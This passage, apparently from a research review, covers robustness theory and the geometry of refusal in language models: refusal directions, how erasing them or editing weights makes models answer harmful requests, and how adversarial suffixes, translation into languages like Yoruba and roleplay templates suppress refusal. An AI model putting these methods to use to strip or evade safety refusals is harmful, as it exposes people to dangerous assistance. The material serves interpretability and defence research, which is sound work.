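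The linear classifier has low capacity but uses all 100,000 features. A classifier that uses only one coordinate would give the same answer after any shift smaller than 1, but it would be right only 51% of the time. In this problem, using few features and having low capacity have opposite effects on robustness.

Rounding adds very little complexity, but in Nakkiran's second problem a robust classifier needs far more. The input is a string z plus one extra number, which is 0 for one class and ε for the other. The class can also be computed from z, but that takes exponential time. A classifier that reads only the extra number gets every unaltered input right. An attacker can erase that number with a change of size ε, and then the classifier has to compute the hard function. Nakkiran picked the function for its difficulty, so the result proves that such a gap can exist but doesn't show how common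 it is.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that a more complicated-looking boundary doesn't always need a richer model. They placed data in small discs around grid points, with the points (a, a) in one class and (a, a + 1) in the other. A straight line between the two diagonals separates the classes, at a distance of 0.35 from the disc centres. Another classifier finds the nearest grid point and checks whether its coordinates add up to an even number. Its boundary looks like a checkerboard and stays 0.5 from every centre. Its class of models is no richer than the linear one by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The proven advantage in robustness is modest, since the theorem guarantees successful attacks on only 0.05% of inputs for the straight line and none for the checkerboard.

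In experiments on the same kind of data, ordinary training gave the simplest boundary and the smallest margin, and adversarial training gave the most complex boundary and the largest margin. Sanyal and colleagues also compared three networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary runs halfway between examples of opposite classes, like the bent boundary above. The networks' boundaries were much simpler and passed much closer to the data. They compared the boundaries visually in two dimensions, where a training set can cover the space densely enough for nearest neighbours to work well.

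### Why gradient descent can miss a robust network

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that gradient descent can miss a robust solution even when the network is large enough to represent one and the training examples are far apart. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

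The proof builds on an earlier result that, once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training steers the weights towards a solution to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This solution satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum but may not have the smallest weights. The smallest weights give the widest margin in input space for a linear classifier, but they may not for a two-layer network.

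Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training examples at right angles to one another, each of length √d, half in each class. One network has a hidden unit for each example, with a negative offset that keeps the unit at zero unless the input is close to that example. Flipping this network's output for any example takes a change of length at least √d/2. A second network has no offsets, which allows its weights to be half as large. It gives every example the same score as the first network does, but each example sits exactly at the point where all the other units switch on. A small step towards all the examples of the opposite class switches on d/2 units, whose outputs add up, so a change of length 2√2 is enough to flip the output. For d = 4,096, that is 2.8, compared with at least 32 for the first network. The fragile network has smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the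 problem that training solves.

The general theorem requires that the training examples have equal length, are nearly at right angles to one another, include a fair share of each class, and are few relative to d. Under these conditions, a single vector flips the network's classification of all m training examples when it is added to those in one class and subtracted from those in the other. Its length is of order √(d/m). The vector is a weighted sum of the training examples, so the same one works on any network that training could produce from that data. In experiments with more examples than the theorem allows, the vector still flipped at least 92% of them, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

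The original theorem covers only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new data drawn from clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. The trained networks classify new inputs well but are still fragile, however many parameters they have.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the fragility on clustered data to networks averaging over subclasses. In their setup, two classes each contain many subclasses, K in total, whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. An ordinary ReLU network tends to learn only the average direction of each class. This is enough to classify new data, but a change to the input slightly longer than 1/√K flips the answer if it adds a little of every subclass in the opposing class and removes a little of every subclass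 in the input's own class.

Their remedy is to raise each hidden unit's output to a power, which suppresses weak matches. If an attacker adds 0.05 along each of 100 opposing directions, a change of total length 0.5, the additions contribute a total of 5 through ordinary ReLU units but only 0.0125 when the outputs are cubed. The hidden units then tend to learn the individual subclasses, and the critical length rises from 1/√K to about 0.71, which is about seven times as long when there are 100 subclasses.

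Min and Vidal proved these distances for classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjectured that training finds those classifiers, and supported this with a partial proof and simulations in 1,000 dimensions. The modified networks were also more robust than ordinary ones, and slightly more accurate, on real images, where the assumptions do not hold exactly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites another paper on the same kind of clustered data, *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*.

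Sanyal and colleagues had found something similar by changing the labels instead of the network. They trained a network on the 100 fine categories of the CIFAR-100 photo collection, then merged its scores into coarser categories. This network made fewer errors than one trained directly on the coarse categories at every attack strength they tried.

### The law of robustness

Extra width didn't make Vardi's networks more robust, but a network can also be too small to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples, each with d numbers, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

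√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the amount of noise and how closely the model fits it.

The law assumes that the labels are partly random and that the model has memorised some of this noise, meaning that its squared error on the training data is below the noise level. It also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional bell curves, spheres and mixtures of these qualify.

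MNIST, for example, has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. Ignoring constants, a model with one parameter per image needs a Lipschitz constant of at least √784 = 28. With 470,400 parameters the bound falls to 10, and with 47 million it falls to 1. The guaranteed radius is |f(x)|/L, so for an input with a score of 1 it is at most 1/28 in the smallest model and at most 1 in the largest.

The proof works by counting functions. It starts with a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the labels, which are random +1s and −1s. By isoperimetry, either the set of inputs where the function is +1 or the set where it is −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so the function can't take both values often unless L is large. The chance that it fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so p must be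 at least about nd/L² for one of them to be likely to fit.

Bubeck and Sellke also give a construction that shows how the extra parameters make a smooth fit possible. The function places a gentle bump of the right sign around each of the n examples, which takes about nd parameters because it has to store all d coordinates of each example. A smaller model with p parameters can store only p/n numbers per example. The examples lie closer together in this compressed form, so the function has to change more steeply between them.

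The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any real input. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with a tiny average slope. A large constant therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that an attack exists. Without the assumption about the inputs, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound of only √(n/p), which barely constrains models with more parameters than examples. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet classifiers need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the estimate depends on guesses about the data's effective dimension, and they call it highly speculative.

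### The case against complicated boundaries

The law doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. Sanyal and colleagues give a more direct reason to stop early, which is that fitting mislabelled points makes the inputs near them vulnerable. Suppose that small balls of radius ρ cover the data, each ball contains only one true class, and a small share of the training labels, chosen at random, are wrong. With enough examples, every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled point. A classifier that fits all the training labels is wrong at that point, so changing any other input in the ball by at most 2ρ can produce an error. For 100 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, about 92,000 examples make every input vulnerable with 99% probability.

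A network that fits wrong labels has an overly complicated boundary, because the boundary bends around individual mistakes. When Sanyal and colleagues added random labels to MNIST, errors on attacked images rose much faster than errors on unaltered ones. In another test, with random labels on 15% of the images, a normally trained network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels. It still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels, so adversarial training reduced memorisation but didn't stop it.

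Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, argue that needlessly complex boundaries generally make classifiers less robust. They found a way to count exactly the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network's boundary. On two-dimensional data arranged in spirals, ordinary training produced 377 pieces on average, training with random noise 272, and adversarial training 259. Accuracy on noisy inputs was 94.3%, 98.1% and 98.9% respectively. The size of the weights rose as the number of pieces fell, so a simpler boundary did not mean a simpler function.

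This evidence is fairly weak. The networks were tiny, and the ordinary ones misclassified 6.4% of clean inputs, so some of their extra pieces were probably mistakes. Piwek and colleagues also measured robustness with random noise, which is a reasonable test in two dimensions but not in thousands.

*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a network's boundary varies between training runs by the share of inputs on which two runs disagree. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with less variable boundaries were more accurate on new images. But adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust, increased the variability. A stable boundary therefore seems to indicate accuracy more than robustness.

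Adversarial training made the boundary more complex on Sanyal's grid and less complex on Piwek's spirals. Both results make sense if the most robust boundary runs midway between the classes. A straight line can separate the classes on the grid, so moving to the midway boundary adds bends. On the spirals, ordinary training leaves stray kinks that the midway boundary doesn't have. If so, the complexity of a robust boundary depends on how the classes are arranged.

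### Predictions for refusal

None of these experiments tested refusal, but if simplicity bias applies to it, refusal would depend on the easiest cue that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the training data, such as alarming words or an openly hostile tone. The model would then answer harmful prompts that lack the cue and refuse harmless prompts that contain it. The model that refused programming questions containing "kill" fits this pattern. Adding a few counterexamples to the training data might not fix the problem. In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored complex ones that were always right.

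The work on clusters suggests treating harmful requests as many subclasses, such as weapons and fraud, that share one label. If models learn only the average of these subclasses, that would explain why one jailbreak can work on unrelated requests, and the same jailbreak should also work on other models trained on similar data. Giving each kind of harm its own label during training should then make refusal more robust, which would be fairly easy to test.

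The law of robustness suggests that language models are already large enough to fit refusal data smoothly. With 100,000 refusal examples and 4,096 numbers per example, the product nd is about 410 million, well below the parameter count of most chat models. If each example is instead a prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is still only about 2.3 for a model with 8 billion parameters. These figures ignore constants, and nobody has shown that text satisfies isoperimetry, which the law assumes. But if they are roughly right, refusal is fragile because of how developers train models, and larger models won't fix it on their own.

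The label-noise theorem predicts poor robustness around borderline requests, where labels are most likely to be inconsistent. A model that memorises a wrong "answer this" label would have a small region of prompts it answers, surrounded by prompts it refuses.

We can tell the two views apart by looking at the shortest paths across the refusal boundary. These should be few and nearly the same for every harmful prompt if the boundary is too simple, but differ from prompt to prompt if it is too complicated.

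## How few internal directions carry refusal

Researchers with access to a model's activations can test whether the same shift moves many prompts across the refusal boundary. They look for a refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which shifting the activations makes refusal more or less likely, and then apply that shift to many prompts.

### Estimating the direction

The usual estimate is a difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and one token, and average each set separately. The estimate is

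r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

where μ stands for the average activation of each set. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the averages are (5, 2) and (1, −1). Then r = (4, 3), which has length 5. Measured along r, the harmful average sits at 5.2 and the harmless average at 0.2.

Differences between individual prompts tend to cancel in the averages, but any systematic difference between the two sets stays in r, whether or not it affects refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different datasets, so r may partly reflect topic or style. Moving along r also isn't necessarily the shortest route to the boundary. If the two sets form round clouds of the same size, the best flat boundary is at right angles to r, but if the clouds are stretched, the boundary usually tilts. To find out whether r controls refusal, researchers have to change the activations and see how the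 model responds.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed r at every layer and at several token positions, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour the least.

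Erasing each activation's component along the direction r made the models answer many harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The first result suggests that r is necessary for refusal, and the second that it is sufficient.

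Erasing the direction had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The two-coordinate example shows how the effect can be so selective, because erasing r moves the average harmful activation by 5.2 but the average harmless one by only 0.2.

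These experiments show roughly which way the boundary lies, but not how close it is, because erasing a component at every layer and token may move the activations far past it. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction's meaning is unclear and may be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, revised the single-direction account. They used gradient descent, rather than averaged activations, to search for directions that control refusal while leaving answers to harmless prompts unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions had fewer side effects. Erasing them lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less, on average, than erasing the difference-in-means direction.

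They then looked for whole cones of refusal directions. A cone consists of every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which the b's are at right angles to one another and no weight λ is negative. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled mixtures controlled refusal. The worst mixtures became less effective as dimensions were added, though this happened more slowly in larger Qwen models, whose activations have more coordinates.

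A cone doesn't prove that the boundary bends. Suppose the boundary is flat and the shortest route to it makes the same angle with all five b's. Each b then has a cosine of 1/√5 with that route, so adding a large enough multiple of any b would cross the boundary, at √5, or about 2.2, times the minimum distance. Erasing is a stricter test because, if a prompt's activation lies along the shortest route, erasing one b reduces the activation's component along that route by only a fifth.

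Even two directions at right angles may not be independent. If r and v are unit vectors at right angles, erasing v from an activation x leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x.

This holds only at the layer of the edit, because the next layer computes its output from the whole activation. Suppose that next layer adds max(0, v·x − 1) to the component along r. An activation with r·x = 1 and v·x = 4 then comes out with a component of 4 along r. Erasing v first keeps that component at 1.

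Wollschläger and colleagues observed this interference between the difference in means and a refusal direction at right angles to it. When they erased either direction, the other became weaker in later layers. The two may therefore be different ways to access the same mechanism.

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models: Concept Cones and Representational Independence" proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if erasing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to being independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Erasing any one of them made models answer far more harmful requests than erasing a random direction did, although the effect shrank with each further direction found. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several at once worked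 better than erasing one, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the difference-in-means direction.

This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, though all the directions came from searches with the same target answers. The directions behave more like contributions to a total than like backups. Removing one is often enough to bring the total below the threshold for refusal, and removing several is more reliable. If the directions were backups, the model would keep refusing after losing one.

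*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) also found that the refuse-or-comply decision is spread over many dimensions. In its July 2026 test on 70 prompts, a linear classifier that used the full activation had an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single direction.

*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that refusal is nonlinear. In six small models, harmful and harmless prompts separated more cleanly in nonlinear two-dimensional maps of the activations than in linear ones. This evidence is weaker because such maps tend to exaggerate clusters and the two sets of prompts came from different datasets.

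### What different refusals share

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as missing information in a question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly different, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited safety or said that it didn't understand.

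A shared component would explain both findings. Suppose each category's direction is an equal mix of a common direction u and a part specific to that category, with all these parts at right angles:

vᵢ = √½·u + √½·eᵢ.

Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, within the range that Joad and colleagues measured. A step along any of them moves the activation 71% as far along u as an equal step along u itself, so they all have a similar effect on refusal.

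Under the same model, erasing one category's direction removes only half of an activation's component along u, whereas erasing the average of all 11 directions removes about 92%, because the category-specific parts largely cancel in the average. Joad and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Erasing a single category's direction eliminated a median of 6.5% of refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen, 19.5% in Llama 3 and 1.3% in Gemma 2. Erasing a direction estimated from a mixture of all the categories eliminated 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%.

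Some refusals may not depend on this shared component. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that using more than one direction gave no further control over safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 3B. But when they instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions could not reliably control the refusals. Erasing those five directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's text less coherent. Erasing the safety direction didn't help much either.

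The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues estimated the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones from refusing and compliant responses to the same prompt. Still, the result suggests that refusals are not low-dimensional in general. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* supports this with its finding that accounting for 80% of the variance in activations took more dimensions for wrongly refused prompts than for correctly refused ones.

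### How repetitive refusals narrow the mechanism

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that safety refusals end up in so few dimensions because the refusals in the training data tend to begin with the same words. The evidence comes from OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates per activation.

Labunets measures concentration by stable rank. Take a matrix M with one row for each harmful prompt, containing the prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how far the rows extend along a set of directions at right angles. The stable rank is

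sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and k if they extend equally along k directions. If the squared singular values are 80, 10 and 10, the stable rank is 1.25, even though the rows span three dimensions.

The argument starts with the first token of a refusal. At the last layer, the gradient of the training loss for that token is

g = −w_r + Σ p_k w_k,

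where w_k is the output layer's vector for token k, p_k is the probability that the model gives that token, and r is the token that the refusal should start with. Training moves the activation against the gradient, so it moves towards w_r and away from the tokens that the model currently expects. If every refusal starts with "I", the pull towards w_r is identical for every prompt.

Varied refusal openings spread the pull over more directions. The target tokens form a matrix with one row per training example and a single 1 in each row, in the column for the opening token. The squared singular values of this matrix are the number of times each opening occurs, so its stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. Sixteen equally common openings give a stable rank of 16. If half of the refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 2, however varied the others are.

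The target matrix doesn't determine the activations by itself, because the model's predictions and earlier layers also affect the gradient. Labunets therefore applied one tiny training step at a time and recorded how the activations moved. Training on refusals moved them towards the refusal direction at layer 7, and training on compliant or random text moved them the other way. The main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56. Across seven sets of prompts, the movements and the model's own refusal activations had similar stable ranks, about 1 to 3, although 60 prompts allow a stable rank of up to 60.

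In a second test, Labunets kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired them with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings. The gradients' stable rank generally rose with the number of openings and was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15.

A third test compared groups of prompts that the model already refused. Groups with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and erasing a single direction removed slightly fewer of their refusals. But those groups may also have covered more varied subjects, which would make any one direction fit them less well.

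The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in equal shares, and compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets erased a single direction. Over all of training, the largest drop in the refusal rate from erasing a direction was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals out of 40 questions.

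This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is encouraging but thin. The evidence comes from one small model and English prompts, and Labunets always tested the direction on the same prompts used to estimate it. The derivation covers only supervised training on the first token of the refusal, not later tokens or reinforcement learning. Labunets did not test erasing several directions, and doesn't expect varied refusals to be a complete defence.

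### Whether the direction is a learned shortcut

Simplicity bias might explain why safety refusals depend on so few directions, and some evidence supports this. Labunets found that OLMo almost never refused and had no effective refusal direction before safety training, but had one after supervised fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues instructed models to refuse, those refusals were harder to control than safety refusals, so the small number of directions may come from safety training rather than from refusal itself.

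The theory of two-layer networks predicts something similar. Vardi and colleagues proved that a single vector could flip the classification of every training example. That vector is a weighted sum of the examples, with opposite signs for the two classes, which is the same form as a difference in means.

Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others showing that some models already refuse a fair number of requests before safety training, and that refusal directions from their chat versions also work in them. In those models, safety training may have strengthened an existing mechanism.

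A larger difficulty is that simplicity bias concerns which input cues a network uses. A model that either refuses or answers has to reduce its evidence to one decision at some point. The refusal direction could encode that decision after the model has combined many cues, and some researchers find that models represent harm separately from refusal. Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features and found a shared core, including features for illicit content and disinformation, plus many features specific to one kind of refusal. This looks more like many cues feeding into one direction than a model relying on a single cue.

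Labunets's mechanism also concerns the output, specifically how refusals begin. It may explain why refusal is easy to erase without explaining which prompts trigger it. The low dimension of refusal is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that models use a shortcut to recognise harm. A better test would vary alarming words and actual harm separately and measure which of them moves activations along the refusal direction.

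### Editing the model and writing prompts

Erasing a direction requires access to the model's internals, which people have for open models but not for models that a company runs on its own servers. Arditi and colleagues made the change permanent by editing the weights, and estimated that this costs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% of harmful test requests with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It answered 79.9% without that prompt, which anyone who has the weights can leave out.

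Someone who can only write prompts has to find words that keep the component along the refusal direction small. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a request, in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix reduced the component to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This shows that a prompt can suppress the direction, but the evidence comes from one suffix in one model.

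Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of their independent directions. The suffixes succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, about as often as erasing that direction did. So text can suppress at least one direction besides the difference in means, even though ordinary prompts generally can't reproduce an edited activation exactly. But the researchers used the model's internals to find the suffixes. Someone with only a chat window would have to find one by trial and error, or hope that a suffix made for another model works.

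Defences against the two kinds of attacker may also differ. Varied refusal openings might slow down someone who erases one direction, but anyone with the weights could erase several. Someone writing prompts only needs wording that moves the activations far enough along the directions, and doesn't need to know how many there are. Labunets did not test whether varied openings make such wording harder to find.

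## How refusal can fail while harm is still recognized

A wide, smooth refusal boundary gives little protection if it is based on the wrong variable. For example, if refusal depends on alarming words, typical harmful requests could lie far from the boundary, yet the model would still answer a harmful request phrased in calm language. Its activations might even distinguish that request from a harmless one, but the decision to refuse wouldn't depend on that distinction.

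### Safety training covers less than the model understands

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of this kind, tracing jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining did. A model may then understand a request written in a code or a rare language without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Developers can add each newly discovered form to the safety data, but if this explanation is right, others will remain as long as pretraining is much broader than safety training.

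Translation is a good test of this because it changes a request's form but not its purpose. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They gave three models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the responses back into English and used a safety classifier to judge whether the model had complied. The table shows the share of harmful prompts answered in five of the languages and a separation score, which is explained below.

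| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, answered | Llama, separation | Qwen2.5 7B, answered | Qwen, separation | Gemma 2 9B, answered | Gemma, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

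Yoruba was by far the worst, but Llama also answered 25.0% of the prompts in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. The classifier recorded only whether a model complied, so some of the Yoruba answers may have been confused or harmless.

Different languages seem to share one refusal mechanism in these models, but harmful prompts in some languages often fail to activate it. When Wang and colleagues erased a refusal direction estimated from English prompts, compliance rose in every language, including from 57% to 87% for Gemma in Yoruba. Erasing directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Adding the English direction instead cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

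Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance a to others in its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models. But Yoruba scored higher than German in Llama and Qwen, even though those models answered far more harmful prompts in Yoruba, so poor separation can't be the whole explanation.

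The missing factor may be where the groups lie relative to the boundary. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 3. English harmful prompts average 5 and harmless ones 0, while the Yoruba averages are 2 and −3. The gap is the same in both languages, and so is the silhouette score if the spread is the same, but the model refuses the typical harmful prompt only in English. Another of the team's experiments fits this idea. They took the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that the model had answered and those it had refused. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts made the model answer 20–70% of them, and subtracting it from those of answered prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them.

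On this reading, the models partly separate harmful from harmless prompts in Yoruba but often refuse neither. Some of the separation might also come from differences between the two datasets.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting markers after the instruction. Deleting those markers made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms at the markers.

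They then examined plainly worded instructions that the models had handled wrongly. At the last token of the whole input, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful instruction that the model answered was grouped with the harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one at that earlier token gives a harmfulness direction. This direction varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did, which is consistent with many cues feeding into one decision.

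Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless instruction's activations can make the model refuse, so refusal alone isn't enough to distinguish their effects. The team therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless instructions from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

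The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The second result is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a typical start to a refusal. Zhao and colleagues said in reply to a reader's question that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting refusal words. If so, the answer would stay "No" even if the model's judgement of harm changed.

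For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some prompts. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *LLM Safety From Within* also reports that a small detector that reads a model's internal layers outperformed open guard models. These detectors show that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but the model may not use it in its decisions.

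Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to isolate the two signals by switching off the attention heads most responsible for refusal. They compared harmful and harmless prompts with those heads off to get a recognition axis. For the execution axis, they measured how much switching the heads on changed the activations for harmful prompts, and subtracted the same change for harmless prompts:

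(harmful, on − harmful, off) − (harmless, on − harmless, off).

The second bracket removes side effects of the heads that are unrelated to refusal. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine between the two axes was about −0.9 in early layers and close to that of random vectors in deep layers.

As the work on multiple refusal directions showed, a cosine near zero doesn't prove independence. The steering experiments are more informative. On 100 ambiguous prompts, adding the recognition axis raised the share of harmful readings to 42% in Llama, 74% in Mistral and 96% in Qwen. Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the prompts they read as harmful, so in those models recognition still triggered refusal. Llama refused only 9.5% and mostly wrote negative content with warnings. This isn't clearly a failure, because an innocent writing prompt doesn't necessarily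 call for a refusal even when the model interprets it darkly.

In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the refusal heads switched off and amplified the recognition axis up to twentyfold. The model never refused, which shows only that recognition could not trigger refusal without those heads.

### Where roleplay weakens the signal

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tracked the harm signal during actual jailbreaks. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, which avoids much of the problem of mismatched datasets, and placed both in four roleplay templates. Models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a template, depending on the model and test set, but 0% to 10.4% when averaged over the four templates.

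Let r be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without roleplay, and δ the same difference with roleplay. The study measured how much of the original difference survived as

δ·r / ‖r‖².

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. When roleplay turned a refusal into a non-refusal, the value in late layers of three models was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that introduce the response. When the model still refused, the value at those later tokens was 0.26–0.30.

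Part of this pattern arises because the models process text from left to right. Instructions placed after the request can't affect the activations at the request itself, so the contrast there could survive even if those instructions later changed the model's assessment. The unwrapped prompts also included a standard system message that most of the roleplay prompts lacked, though Gemma showed the same pattern with no such message in either condition.

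Editing the activations gives stronger evidence that the later tokens matter. When Chowdhury and colleagues added back the missing part of the difference where the response begins, the model in some settings again refused every request used to calculate the edit. In a later experiment on held-out requests, they reversed the average effect of the template's fictional scenario. This also restored some refusals, but it raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so restoring refusal doesn't necessarily restore its link to harm.

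Jailbreaks can also weaken a model's recognition of harm. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training the harmfulness and refusal directions to move together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the response begins. Some jailbreaks may therefore disguise the harm, while others stop the model from refusing harm it recognizes.

Models seem to recognize harm before safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* found that directions taken from late in pretraining could modestly steer the finished chat model, and that directions taken after safety training worked much better. But Labunets found no effective refusal direction in a model of the same family before safety training. These findings suggest that safety training connects refusal to an existing harm signal and strengthens that signal.

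### The part of refusal that doesn't depend on harm

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) express the gap between harm and refusal as a geometric quantity. Let x contain all the numbers in a prompt's token embeddings. The answering score is the component of the model's final activations along a direction Y that distinguishes answering from refusing. It is negative when the model refuses.

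If J is the matrix of derivatives of the final activations with respect to x, then

g = JᵀY

is the gradient of the answering score. It is the refusal signal "pulled back" from the end of the network to the input, and it gives the effect on the score of a small change to each input number.

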